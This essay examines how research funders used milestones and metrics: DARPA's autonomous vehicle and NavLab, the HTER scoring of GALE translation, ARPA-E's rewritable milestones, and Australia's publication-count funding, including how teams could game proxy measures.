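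Kanade was not neutral, since his university had its own vehicle. His complaint was also more accurate for 1985 than for 1987. In the summer of 1986 Martin Marietta began adopting Carnegie Mellon's software for planning paths and detecting obstacles, and it later installed Warp, a fast parallel computer designed by the university. In the summer of 1987 another contractor, Hughes, tested its own planning software on the vehicle, which drove itself across open country around gullies, bushes and rocks. But the engineers who gave the warning in 1985 and the BDM observer were not rivals, and their concerns support Kanade's main point.

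DARPA followed the panel's recommendations, quietly abandoned the milestones, and kept the vehicle as a test bed for outside researchers. Few came, and those who did mostly wanted to collect images from its sensors to take back to their laboratories.

This suggests that the demonstrations were not the only thing keeping researchers away. Denver was a long trip for most of them. For years Martin Marietta's computers had not run Unix, the operating system universities used, and the company had no connection to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, until at least late 1987. Many academics were also not especially interested in making their programs work on a real vehicle, and removing a bad milestone did not by itself give them a reason to do so.

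The test bed alone would have cost $3 to $4 million a year, and the Army, its intended user, would not support it. Leighty and Lane had reported in 1985 that Army users saw a need for autonomous vehicles, but the Army had no formal requirement for one. One officer complained that the machine was so huge, slow and white that it would be an easy target. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency. Cost and the lack of a customer probably explain the cancellation better than the distortion of the research does.

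### NavLab, the vehicle without yearly milestones

Ohlander had doubted from early on that Martin Marietta would have time for other people's experiments. He also had "a hankering to just see what a university could do" with much less money. In May 1985, with his support, Carnegie Mellon proposed to turn Chevrolet vans into robots, later called NavLab. The university offered the first two for less than $1.2 million and up to three more at $265,000 each. A budget crisis in 1986 left the university with only one van.

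NavLab had room for its computers and the graduate students who programmed them, so the students could fix faults on the spot. In early tests it moved at 10 centimeters per second, or about a third of a kilometer per hour, which was too slow to meet any of Martin Marietta's milestones. In an account of Strategic Computing's three applications, the Good Science Project argues that freedom from those milestones let Carnegie Mellon work on accuracy first and wait for faster computers. The university still had to show results, and in November 1986 it demonstrated a road-following system to DARPA officials in a Pittsburgh park.

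The largest advance came from a graduate student, Dean Pomerleau. His system, ALVINN, was a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. It learned which features of the road mattered from examples of a person driving. This removed much of the hand adjustment that had taken Martin Marietta so much time. According to the National Research Council, ALVINN raised road speeds from 20 km/h to more than 80 km/h by 1991. In 1995 a later NavLab, using a newer system that combined Pomerleau's approach with older methods, steered itself for 98 percent of a drive from Washington to San Diego.

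The most useful result, ALVINN, used a neural network. Strategic Computing had given little weight to neural networks, so a milestone based on its 1983 plan would probably not have led anyone to ALVINN. This is the case's best evidence for Kahn's view that nobody could specify in advance what good research would produce.

The comparison with NavLab is weak evidence that canceling milestones produces better research, because the two projects differed in many other ways. Carnegie Mellon, which built NavLab, already had two robots and a tradition of building complete systems, while Martin Marietta was an aerospace contractor that DARPA had hired to integrate other people's work. NavLab also started later and ran for far longer, on faster computers. The first phase of Martin Marietta's vehicle cost DARPA more than $13 million and NavLab cost $1.2 million, but the NavLab figure leaves out the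 university's separate research contracts, so the real difference was smaller. And Pomerleau might have had the same idea at a university with yearly milestones.

NavLab also failed at one of the tasks Martin Marietta had neglected, combining the other vision researchers' work into one system. Carnegie Mellon had agreed to do this but soon decided that its own software worked better, and very little of the other groups' work ended up in either vehicle. The university later built its second NavLab with money from a DARPA manager whose own Army-backed vehicle program, Demo II, was again organized around demonstrations.

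The naval planning system may be a better comparison, since it belonged to the same program and also had to be demonstrated. Its developers worked in a room near the operational headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii. They used the same data as the headquarters, and naval officers tried each version and reported what was wrong with it. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, the system had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. Roland and Shiman consider it the most successful of the original applications. A good demonstration meant that officers could do their own work faster, so the measure was close to the goal, whereas the Army had no comparable stake in how fast the Autonomous Land Vehicle drove down a private road in Colorado.

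### The case for the demonstrations

Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the technology it was meant to advance and used up money that DARPA might have spent better on research. The National Research Council is more favorable. It calls the vehicle the next major advance in outdoor driving by robots and credits it with the first cross-country drive based on sensor data. The vehicle was also the first mobile robot to combine a color video camera with a laser scanner. FlightGlobal likewise reported that it had helped lead to later ground robots, but that report came from a 25th-anniversary event that Lockheed Martin hosted, where praise would be expected.

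The Good Science Project accepts that the demonstrations distorted Martin Marietta's work, but values the vehicle because it made vision researchers deal with real roads. Shadows and dirt on the pavement exposed weaknesses that had not shown up with laboratory images. On this view, the early demonstrations were useful, and DARPA was right to move on to NavLab once they no longer were.

Cooper's political argument has also held up well. With Strategic Computing, DARPA's budget for computer vision rose from $2 or $3 million a year to $8 or $9 million, and NavLab was one of the projects it paid for. Without a vehicle to show Congress, there might have been no money for slower, more patient work. If so, the demonstrations helped fund the kind of research they were crowding out at Martin Marietta. As a possible solution, Martin Marietta proposed in July 1985 to use one vehicle for demonstrations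 and another for research, but the demonstrations had already left it too stretched to run both.

Even from a perfect record, DARPA could have learned little about how the vehicle would drive anywhere else. For the cross-country runs, engineers chose routes free of obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, meaning those much under two or three feet high. The National Research Council found the same practice in the Army's later demonstration programs and warned that the published speeds did not show what the vehicles could do on unknown ground. In 2002 it wrote that experiments on such ground had, for the most part, not yet been done.

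## DARPA's speech and translation tests after 1986: measurement by a neutral tester

In the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, DARPA's teams had some control over how hard their tests were. Carnegie Mellon picked the grammar for its speech system, and Martin Marietta's engineers picked routes without small obstacles. In the mid-1980s DARPA began giving all its speech teams the same task, and a government laboratory, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored them on material they had not seen. This settled most arguments about which team had done best, but not whether the score measured the right thing. That problem became serious when DARPA set strict yearly targets for machine translation in 2005.

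### Pierce's charge and Wayne's answer

John Pierce, who advised against DARPA's 1971 speech program, wrote in 1969 that the field attracted money through "glamour" and "deceit", which blinded researchers as much as their funders. He complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that "either does very little or flops in an obscure way", and that nobody learned anything definite from it. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, argues that DARPA later designed its test rules to answer exactly this criticism.

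The disputed tests of 1976 seemed to prove Pierce right, and DARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984. Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, won support for the new work by putting evaluation at its center. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no other kind of program could have been funded in America at the time. By 1987 DARPA was organizing most of its speech and language research around evaluation, according to the summary of a talk at an American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting (AAAS, 2011).

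Liberman describes the method as a "common task". DARPA first worked with the researchers on an evaluation plan that defined the task in detail, then published it. NIST wrote the scoring software and released it at the start, so everyone knew how mistakes would count. In speech recognition the usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says 100 words and the transcript has three wrong, one missing and one extra, the error rate is 5 percent.

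All the teams received the same practice test and the same data for building their systems. DARPA held back the final test, so nobody could tune a system to the answers. NIST scored the results, and each team then had to explain its methods to DARPA and its competitors, so no system could fail "in an obscure way".

Many researchers resented this. Liberman sums up their complaint as "It's like being in first grade again". Some who shared Pierce's doubts thought the project was impossible and that measurement would not change that.

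### What the tests achieved, and what they cost

Wayne's method gave DARPA comparable results every year, which the agency could show to the people who controlled its budget. Because the scoring software was automatic and public, researchers could also test a new idea as soon as they had it. Liberman recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Most progress came from many small improvements, and errors tended to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a limit set by the task and the data. At 10 percent a year, for example, a system's errors would halve in about seven years.

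Groups from outside DARPA's programs also took part in the tests, many of them without funding. The National Research Council lists AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI among the participants. It found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon appeared in products. According to the AAAS summary, the tests began "as an attempt to ensure against fraud" and then became a very effective way for researchers to communicate. Liberman is not neutral, since he works at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which exists to supply such data. But the National Research Council, which had no similar stake, describes the same rapid spread of methods.

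The council also thought that the tests may have narrowed the range of approaches. Critics took this as a sign that DARPA had become less interested in basic research. A team whose unfamiliar method makes 20 percent more errors than the standard one has good reason to drop it before the next test, even if five more years of work would make it the better method. Sharing results adds to this pressure, because every team can see which methods currently score best. How much the field lost is unknown, because nobody can count the ideas that researchers abandoned or never tried.

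The teams were making an honest effort at a task DARPA had chosen, not gaming it, and better transcription was close to what DARPA wanted. Finding a score that stayed close to the goal was harder for translation.

### GALE and the trouble with BLEU

DARPA started Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE) in 2005 to produce software that translated Arabic and Chinese news, broadcasts and websites into English and picked out what the US military needed to know. It hired three teams, led by BBN, IBM and SRI. The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation* reported that the agency would test the teams every year and could drop the worst one or end the program.

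The contract DARPA (2005) signed with SRI shows how much depended on these decisions. It provided $13.9 million for the first year and gave the government the option of four more years, worth about $59 million in total. DARPA paid SRI's costs plus a fixed fee, so a high score could win the team another year of work but no bonus.

From 2002 to 2005, NIST scored DARPA's translation tests with BLEU, an automatic measure that IBM introduced in 2001. BLEU counts how many short sequences of words in a machine's translation also occur in translations by people. It is cheap to run and always gives the same translation the same score, but it penalizes good translations that use different words. Denkowski and Lavie, in *Challenges in Predicting Machine Translation Utility for Human Post-Editors*, give an example from a later test. A human translator had written that the rate of unemployment in France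 "has remained stable in the 3rd quarter". One system produced "The unemployment rate remains stable in the third quarter in France", which needs no correction, and BLEU gave it 0.16 out of 1. Another system put the words in the wrong order, ending with "in the third quarter in France stable", and scored 0.26.

GALE's program manager, Joseph Olive, had similar objections. Olive (2006), in *Language Research at DARPA*, called BLEU a great research tool but said it was not sensitive to whether a translation was accurate or comprehensible. He also thought it favored statistical systems, which learn from large collections of translated text, over systems built on linguistic rules. Olive wanted GALE to combine the two approaches, and a biased score would have pushed the teams towards the statistical one.

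Olive also described a more direct test, in which people read a machine's translation and answered questions about it, such as why an Egyptian actress had to change her travel plans. This is close to what a military analyst does. But readers can guess a lot from context, and Olive thought counting corrections was the better measure for translations that were already 90 to 95 percent accurate, which was GALE's target.

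### Counting human corrections

GALE's replacement for BLEU was the human-targeted translation error rate, or HTER. An editor who is a native English speaker compares the machine's output with a careful human translation, called the reference. The editor changes the output as little as possible until it is understandable and has the same meaning as the reference. A program then counts the changes:

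HTER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions + shifts) / words in the reference

A shift moves a run of words to another place and counts as one edit, however many words it moves. GALE's accuracy figures are 100 percent minus HTER.

Language Log's *HTER* (2008), a blog post by Liberman, works through an example. In the reference translation, police had arrested three employees of a haulage firm on suspicion of dumping chemical waste, and it was not yet clear what the waste was. The machine translation began "Of the three officers arrested for dumping the chemical waste, a freight industry" and went on to say that this industry "is still not clear" about the waste. The editor made 10 edits: two deletions, six insertions and two shifts. The reference has 34 words, counting its two periods, so the HTER is 10/34, or 29.4 percent.

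By GALE's definition, this garbled sentence was 70.6 percent accurate, only about four points below the second-phase target for Chinese news. A stricter editor would have made the score worse, because the corrected version still has "officers" where the reference has "employees" and leaves out "on suspicion".

Snover, Dorr and colleagues, who designed the measure, knew how much the score depended on the editor. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, they coached their editors to keep the number of edits low, because an editor without that incentive might paste in the reference. The program divided the number of edits by the length of the original reference, since dividing by the length of the corrected version would have let "crafty annotators" lower the error rate by writing longer sentences. When other people checked the corrections, the average error rate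 rose, because the first editors had tended to favor the machine.

In a trial before GALE's first test, NIST measured how much scores varied between editors. Przybocki, Sanders and Le report in *Edit Distance* that five volunteers corrected three systems' translations of the same 10 Arabic documents. Their scores ranged from 25.1 to 27.9 percent for the best system and from 41.4 to 50.7 percent for the worst. In a second trial, on Chinese documents, HTER correlated somewhat better than BLEU with careful human judgments of meaning (0.83 versus 0.76). NIST therefore had some grounds for preferring HTER, although it accepted that the new test would be neither automatic nor completely repeatable.

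IBM's team found a much larger gap. In GALE's official process, several people corrected each translation, and the final score used the version of each passage with the fewest edits. For IBM's Arabic newswire, this lowered the error rate from 21.2 percent after the first round to 16.5 percent. Roukos (2006), in *Rosetta*, reports that IBM also had its own editors correct 18 Arabic documents from all three teams. IBM's editors found error rates of 33 to 34 percent, compared with the official editors' 19 to 21 percent.

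GALE's first-year limit was 25 percent, so on those documents every team passed with the official editors and would have failed with IBM's. Both groups of editors ranked the teams in the same order. HTER could therefore be a reasonable way to compare teams but a poor way to decide whether any of them had reached a fixed number, as a go/no-go decision required.

### Targets and results

The table gives the main targets and the results for BBN's team, whose scores are the best documented.

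| Phase | Target | Result for BBN's team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2006) | Average accuracy of 75% for text and 65% for speech | Text: 75.3% Arabic, 75.2% Chinese. Speech: 69.4% Arabic, 67.1% Chinese |
| 2 | Newswire: 80% for Arabic and 75% for Chinese, on 90% of the material | Reportedly met its newswire goals, though Chinese results across the program were disappointing |
| 3 | Speech: 85% accuracy on 85% of Arabic, and 80% on 80% of Chinese | Passed all four Arabic tests, including text, and one of four Chinese tests |

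*High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* (Bergstein, 2006) reports the first-year scores. DARPA had estimated that the best systems before GALE were about 55 percent accurate on foreign news, so the improvement was probably real even allowing for differences between editors. But BBN passed both text tests by 0.3 points or less, and NIST's volunteers had differed by almost three points on the easiest system, so BBN might have failed with other editors.

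DARPA took three months to announce its decision and then kept all three teams. It also changed the rule so that, from the second year, a large share of the documents had to reach the target individually. An average lets a team make up for useless translations with very good ones. If eight documents are 85 percent accurate and two are 35 percent accurate, the average is 75 percent, which was enough to pass under the old rule, although an analyst could do little with the two bad ones. The new rule was a better milestone, and DARPA could introduce it quickly because it was already testing every year.

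Liberman reported in 2008 that teams in the second phase did worse against their Chinese targets than their Arabic ones, even though the Chinese targets were lower. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reported that BBN had met its goals for newswire and broadcast news in the first two years, but did not name the languages. It also reported $5 million in extra funding to help BBN meet its Chinese goals, so the claim of success probably applies mainly to Arabic.

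In *AGILE*, the final report from BBN's team on the third phase, Makhoul (2010) reports that the team passed the Chinese test for web text and came close on newswire, broadcast news and broadcast conversation. These were the best results of any team. BBN also found that human translators translated less accurately from Chinese than from Arabic, which suggests that DARPA's lower targets for Chinese did not allow enough for the difference.

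GALE's "go/no-go" targets worked more like strong advice to the program manager than like a rule, since missing one did not end a team's work. DARPA gave BBN more money for Chinese after poor second-phase results, and UPI (2009) reported another $14 million for Arabic in July 2009. This may well have been sensible, since BBN was ahead of its competitors and the problem was harder than expected.

### How the teams adapted to the new score

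With HTER, teams lost one of the best features of Wayne's method, the ability to test every new idea. Snover and colleagues found that a good correction took three to seven minutes per sentence, so the teams looked for automatic scores that would predict HTER.

One automatic measure was the translation edit rate (TER), which counts edits against an ordinary reference without human correction. Denkowski and Lavie report that a combination of TER and BLEU tracked HTER better than BLEU alone, and that developers adapted a standard tuning program to optimize systems for this combination. BBN's team reported some of its third-phase progress using the combined score. Other researchers adjusted two more automatic measures to agree with HTER as closely as possible. IBM tried to predict the HTER of single newswire documents from BLEU or TER, and was typically off by five to six points.

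The teams were therefore optimizing an automatic proxy for HTER, which was itself a proxy for useful translation. I consider most of this honest effort, because they published their methods and a lower edit count usually means a better translation.

HTER counts every edit equally, however much it affects the meaning. Olive explained the scoring with a machine translation that placed an assassination in "the city of penalty" instead of the Iraqi city of Baquba. Correcting the city's name counted as one edit, and so did changing "the brothers" to "your brothers" earlier in the sentence. An intelligence analyst would care far more about the city, but fixing either error improved a team's score by the same amount.

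Denkowski and Lavie found similar cases in Czech news. In one, the reference said that only the best of many applicants would fly to the USA. Judges preferred a clumsy translation that conveyed this over a smoother one that said "customers" instead of "applicants". The clumsy version had an HTER of 40 percent and the misleading one 20 percent. There is no sign that any GALE team exploited this on purpose, but a team that tuned its system to the score could have drifted toward misleading translations without noticing.

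### Later doubts about HTER

The evidence for HTER was thin when GALE adopted it. Snover and colleagues had tested it on 100 Arabic sentences translated by a strong system and a weak one, which almost any measure can tell apart. Three of the five authors worked at BBN, including John Makhoul, who led its GALE team. They wrote that they did not claim HTER was the definitive measure. Still, a company that had to meet GALE's target had helped make the case for the measure DARPA used.

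In *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?* (2016), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues repeated the comparison with 131 systems and nine language pairs. They collected at least 15 human ratings for each translation and did not coach their editors. The correlation between HTER and the ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.78. They also applied BLEU to the human-corrected translations. It agreed with the ratings significantly better than HTER did for two language pairs, with no significant difference for the other seven.

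This is stronger evidence against the edit-counting formula than against the use of human editors, because measures based on human corrections nearly always did much better than the same measures without them. It is only indirect evidence about GALE. None of the nine pairs included Arabic or Chinese, four had just 70 translations each, and the study scored single sentences, where any measure is noisier than over a whole test.

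A better check on GALE's milestones would be whether the software helped the military. Robinson, in *Soldiers Search Syntax*, reported that a dozen systems were in use, including in Baghdad. US Central Command received about 5,000 Arabic articles a week, and after the software had translated and filtered them, analysts sent only about 300 to human translators. Robinson credits this reduction to GALE, but Olive's 2006 presentation gives the same two figures for May 2005, six months before DARPA signed SRI's contract. The software used then came from earlier research, and Olive put its accuracy at about 55 percent.

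Analysts could evidently use rough English to decide which articles were worth a proper translation, but they would have needed GALE's 95 percent accuracy to rely on machine translation alone. HTER could not show how much each further gain in accuracy was worth to them. A milestone based on their time or mistakes might have.

### What a neutral tester can prevent

Because NIST ran the test, a team could no longer choose an easier version of the task, mark its own work, or report only its best run. If DARPA kept the test material secret until the day of the test, the team could not prepare answers in advance either. These protections guard against much of what went wrong in 1976 and most selective reporting.

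NIST did not control every part of the test. In GALE's first year, the teams took the Arabic and Chinese material, ran their own software on it and sent back the results, an arrangement Bergstein described as an honor system. A team could have had an Arabic speaker improve the worst translations before returning them. Nobody has suggested that any team did, and the competitors knew one another's methods well, but NIST could have ruled it out only by running the software itself.

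NIST also had no say in what counted toward the score. NIST's *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* describes the metric "as defined by" the program, meaning DARPA. The testers could make sure that an editor correctly counted "the city of penalty" as one error, but not that one error was the right weight for that mistake. DARPA, not NIST, decided what happened after a missed target, and its managers had their own reasons to want the program to continue.

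DARPA kept HTER for GALE's successor, BOLT, and dealt with one of the measure's drawbacks. Under NIST's evaluation plan, the teams received the full scoring details, including every correction, for a separate set of about 5,000 words per language and type of text, so they could study their mistakes without seeing how NIST had scored the main test. But NIST limited the BOLT translation test to the two teams that DARPA was funding. This excluded outside groups with unusual methods, which could enter Wayne's speech tests and show that the funded teams had overlooked something.

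## ARPA-E: milestones that program staff can rewrite

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds high-risk energy research within the US Department of Energy. Its staff negotiate separate milestones with every research team and review them each quarter. DARPA kept funding GALE teams that had missed their targets, but ARPA-E's staff can rewrite the milestones themselves while a project is running. This power helps when a milestone has stopped making sense, but it also makes it easy to excuse a team that has fallen short.

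Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 on DARPA's model, and the agency made its first awards in 2009. By March 2026 it had given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, according to AAU (2026), an association of research universities that supports the agency. Legislators wrote in a report on the 2007 law that the director should start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure projects" that missed their milestones (quoted in the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E*, 2017). In practice, staff have changed projects far more often than they have ended them.

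### How a project runs

An ARPA-E program starts with a published technical target. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) gives the example of BEEST, a 2010 program for electric car batteries. The agency wanted batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. BEEST funded 10 teams from a $35 million budget. A program director, ARPA-E's equivalent of DARPA's program manager, designs the program and recommends which teams to fund.

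Each team then agrees on milestones and dates with the program director. Kizilyalli (2022), an associate director of the agency, described negotiating both technical and market milestones at the start. In the agency's first six years, the average award was $2.3 million, and projects were scheduled to last between six months and four years.

The teams measure their own results. ARPA-E's *GOPHURRS Technical Project Management Aspects* (2024), a briefing for teams working on underground power lines, calls the quarterly report a "self-assessment" and asks for 10 to 15 pages of supporting data. It asks teams to show that they met their milestones, adding "don't just say that you did". After a review meeting, the agency gives its own rating, which may differ from the team's. Green means the milestone is complete and the team has satisfied every requirement. Yellow means the team will probably still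 meet the milestone, or that its result fell slightly short. Red means the result was much worse than required.

When a team misses a milestone, the program director tries to find out why. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or drop it. If a team meets its milestones too easily, the director may make later ones harder or bring them forward.

If milestones are fixed and a research team learns something new, the funder can only hold the team to an outdated plan or stop paying. Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) describes the choices open to ARPA-E's staff as "real options", a finance term for the right to change an investment as one learns more about it. Staff can end a project, or cut or extend its budget or timeline. A director who can stop a project after a year can take a chance on a more unusual proposal.

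### What the agency's records show

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney analyzed ARPA-E's internal project records, first as consultants to the National Academies and later in their own papers. The records run to the end of 2015 and include every project's quarterly progress reports. By then, the agency had started 471 projects, and 234 of them had ended.

The National Academies reported that at least 45 percent of ARPA-E projects had a milestone added or deleted partway through. In 17 percent of projects, milestones were added or deleted in at least 25 percent of the quarters measured, or about once a year or more. Milestones probably changed more often than these figures show, because staff sometimes changed the target within an existing milestone, and the agency's database recorded only additions and deletions.

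*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff were also more likely to expand budgets and timelines than to cut them. On average, staff added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its length.

The National Academies report that staff ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, but elsewhere they count only 234 completed projects, so the 440 probably includes some that were still running. The share ended early was therefore between 6 and 11 percent.

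Across all projects, program directors rated 55 percent of quarters green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. The table shows how a project's rating tended to change from one quarter to the next.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

The National Academies noted that a yellow project was more likely to improve than to get worse. But green was the most common rating, and a green rating cannot improve. Combining the table with the share of quarters in each color gives roughly three downgrades for every two upgrades, so directors were not simply approving whatever teams sent them.

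Goldstein and Kearney found that staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and did so more in response to poor performance than to strong. Well-rated projects tended to get larger budgets, and staff were far more likely to end projects that had missed major milestones. All but three of the projects that staff ended early were rated red in their last quarter.

Still, most projects survived a red rating. About 39 percent of projects had at least one red quarter, and staff ended so few projects that at least 70 percent of those must have run to full term. The National Academies defend this staff discretion. A rule that ended any project after two red quarters in a row might end a good project because its lead scientist had been ill.

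These findings come from several publications but essentially one set of records. The four people who wrote *Funding Breakthrough Research* had all worked on the National Academies' assessment, two as committee members and two as consultants. Kearney has also disclosed working as an investor at a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E. Nobody has checked the counts against a separate source, though these connections are no reason to doubt them.

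### Learning, or lowering the bar

A changed milestone may reflect something the team has learned, or it may just set the target at what the team has already achieved. Suppose a battery team promises a cell that stores 300 watt-hours per kilogram by month 18, but reaches 240. The program director then changes the milestone to 240 watt-hours per kilogram for 1,000 charges.

The team may have discovered that cells storing more energy wear out quickly, and that a durable cell at 240 would be more useful in a car. Or it may have been unable to get any further, already knew that its cell would last for 1,000 charges, and persuaded the director to accept what it had. In both cases, ARPA-E's database would show one milestone deleted and another added, or might show nothing if the director had only edited the number. Either way, the project's rating could improve from yellow to green without any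 change in the battery.

Staff judge each project against its current milestones, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right. Goldstein and Kearney found correlations between milestone changes and ratings, but the National Academies cautioned that these did not show which caused which. To find out, the agency would have to record exactly why staff changed each milestone and find a comparison group, which is very difficult in a government program.

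Some evidence suggests that staff could at least recognize weak projects. Goldstein and Kearney found that projects with a reduced budget or shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. Outputs such as papers and patents are a useful check because a team doesn't produce more of them when a director lowers its target. But losing the last year of a three-year plan could itself reduce a team's output, since that may be when it would have published. The finding is also about cuts, so it is little evidence of whether staff were right to rewrite the milestones of projects that continued.

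The scarcity of red ratings is suspicious. ARPA-E says it takes large risks, and it warns in its latest funding notice for early-career researchers, *Inspiring Generations of New Innovators to Impact Technologies in Energy 2026* (2026), that many projects "will fail to progress". Yet 61 percent of the projects in the records never had a red quarter. Teams may have agreed to milestones they were fairly sure of meeting, or directors may have made the milestones easier before a project could be rated red. An innocent explanation is that a technology can pass every laboratory milestone and fail later because it costs too much to manufacture.

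The records show that staff intervened often, reacted to poor results and stopped some failing projects, but not whether the new milestones served the agency's goals better than the old ones.

Better record-keeping would resolve much of this. ARPA-E could keep every original milestone and report the final result against both versions. The battery team's result would then be listed as 80 percent of its first target and 100 percent of its second. ARPA-E could also record when each team got the result that met the new target. If teams usually had that result before the change, directors were probably making the milestones easier. Outside experts could also compare the old and new milestones, without knowing the team's results, and judge which was closer to the program's purpose.

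The program's published target is another check, because it stays visible even if a director privately rewrites one team's milestone. Anyone can see that BEEST's target was $250 per kilowatt-hour. Published targets can also be useful outside the agency. Azoulay and colleagues write that the target of $100 per kilowatt-hour that ARPA-E set for a 2010 electricity storage program became the industry's usual cost benchmark.

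### Dependence on the program director

Flexible milestones work only if the program director can tell whether a team wants to change a milestone because it discovered something or because it needs an excuse. All 32 directors whom the National Academies studied had research doctorates, and technical contractors help them follow each project. But Azoulay and colleagues warn that the more freedom an agency gives its staff, the more its results depend on their talent.

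Directors serve three-year terms, which the agency may renew. Goldstein and Kearney argue that because directors can't expect a lifelong career at ARPA-E, they have no reason to build a record of safe choices. This should make it easier for them to admit that a project has failed. It also makes them less accountable, since a program's failure may not affect their next job.

Program directors serve short terms, but they still have reasons to protect their projects. Former directors often return to universities or companies in the same field, where a reputation for running successful programs is valuable. Directors also have their own judgment to defend when they back a proposal over ones that outside reviewers scored higher. About half of the projects ARPA-E selected would not have been chosen if it had ranked proposals by those scores alone.

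Turnover among program directors may help, because a new director has less reason to defend a predecessor's choices. About 70 percent of projects changed director at least once. Goldstein and Kearney found no significant relationship between a change of director and whether a project ended early, finished green or finished red. This is mildly reassuring, because projects that relied on one friendly director should have done worse when that director left. But a new director may be rating the project against milestones that the old one had already softened.

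A team could game a friendly program director without saying anything false. It probably knows better than the director which milestones are difficult, so it can propose easy ones in the first negotiation. It can then avoid beating them by too much, in case the director makes later ones harder. If it expects to miss a target, it can describe the problem as a discovery and suggest a new milestone that it is already close to meeting. A director who has visited the laboratory, likes the researchers and wants the program to succeed might agree in good faith. There is no evidence that ARPA-E's teams have done this, but the agency's records probably wouldn't show it if they had.

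ARPA-E's reporting rules could make such gaming harder to detect. In its 2024 briefing, ARPA-E tells teams to save confidential data for meetings instead of putting it in their quarterly reports. This protects trade secrets, but a later director or an auditor may never see the evidence that justified changing a milestone. ARPA-E also tells teams to emphasize data on their milestones over "secondary efforts" in their laboratories. This keeps reports short, but a director may not hear about unexpected results, which are among the best reasons to change a milestone.

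### Whether the projects served the goal

In 2017, the National Academies saw clear signs that ARPA-E was making progress towards its goals, which include reducing emissions and energy imports, but thought it was too early to expect the agency to have fully achieved them. *Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) found that startups funded by ARPA-E had a strong advantage in innovation over every comparison group. They also did better in business than companies whose applications ARPA-E had rejected, but not significantly better than other clean-energy startups.

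This may have little to do with milestones, since a new energy technology can take decades to reach the market and most ARPA-E projects last about three years. The agency has tried to narrow that gap by adding milestones for bringing the technology to market, and in 2015 it began rating projects on those as well. The National Academies warned that these milestones could become a burden if a team had to attract investors before it knew whether its technology worked. Investment is also only a proxy for useful technology. AAU reports that ARPA-E's projects have drawn nearly $15.2 billion in later private investment, but that figure does not show how much investors would have provided anyway.

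ARPA-E still leaves much to individual judgment. Its 2026 notice for early-career researchers limits awards to $500,000 but lets the agency's director give a researcher another $250,000 to continue the work.

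## Public research grants tied to publication counts: Australia, Italy and Lithuania

DARPA and ARPA-E pay chosen teams to reach a technical goal, but governments also fund ordinary university research by results, with no goal more specific than good science. Under a national performance-based funding system, the government counts what universities have already published, often along with other measures, and divides money among them accordingly. Fourteen countries had such a system by 2010, and 16 members of the European Union had one by 2015 (Dagienė, 2025, *Quantitative research assessment and its unintended consequences*).

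Most of these schemes have no milestones in the strict sense, because no official decides on a set date whether a university's research should continue. A university that publishes more gets a little more money. Goodhart's law is still relevant because the schemes reward people for raising a measure, and Strathern's version of the law came from British university audits.

These schemes also offer far more observations than any DARPA program. The speech program of the 1970s ended with a comparison of four systems, whereas Australia's universities published about 60,000 indexed papers between 1996 and 2000. Samples this large allow a study to detect a modest change in behavior and compare fields, institutions and countries. Whether the science improved is much harder to determine, because there is no direct test of a national research system's performance. Most studies rely on citations, which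 are another proxy.

### Australia's price for a paper

In the 1990s, Australia's government set aside about 5 percent of its block grants to universities for research, separate from the peer-reviewed project grants awarded by two research councils. A formula divided this money among the universities. At first it was based only on the outside income each had raised, but in 1995 the government added graduate students and a count of publications. According to *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler 2004), publications had a weight of 12.5 percent in the main research scheme in 1996 and 10 percent in 2000.

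Australian universities soon worked out how much funding each publication earned them. In 1996, A$32.1 million depended on about 42,000 publications, or A$761 each. By 2002 the government was allocating much more of its research funding by formula, and a journal article earned a university about A$3,300. A book counted as five articles. The formula did not measure quality, so a discovery published in *Nature* earned the same as a routine result in an obscure journal.

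Universities submitted their own lists of publications. After a sample audit of the 1994 lists, the government cut the types of publication that counted from 22 to four. Outside auditors made universities prove that the journals they listed used peer review, but accepted any journal indexed by the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), an American company, without further proof. Publishing in an indexed journal was therefore the easiest way to earn grant money.

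Linda Butler, a researcher at the Australian National University, divided the journals in ISI's Science Citation Index into four groups by how many citations their papers received on average. She then calculated how Australian universities' share of the papers in each group had changed.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
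| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

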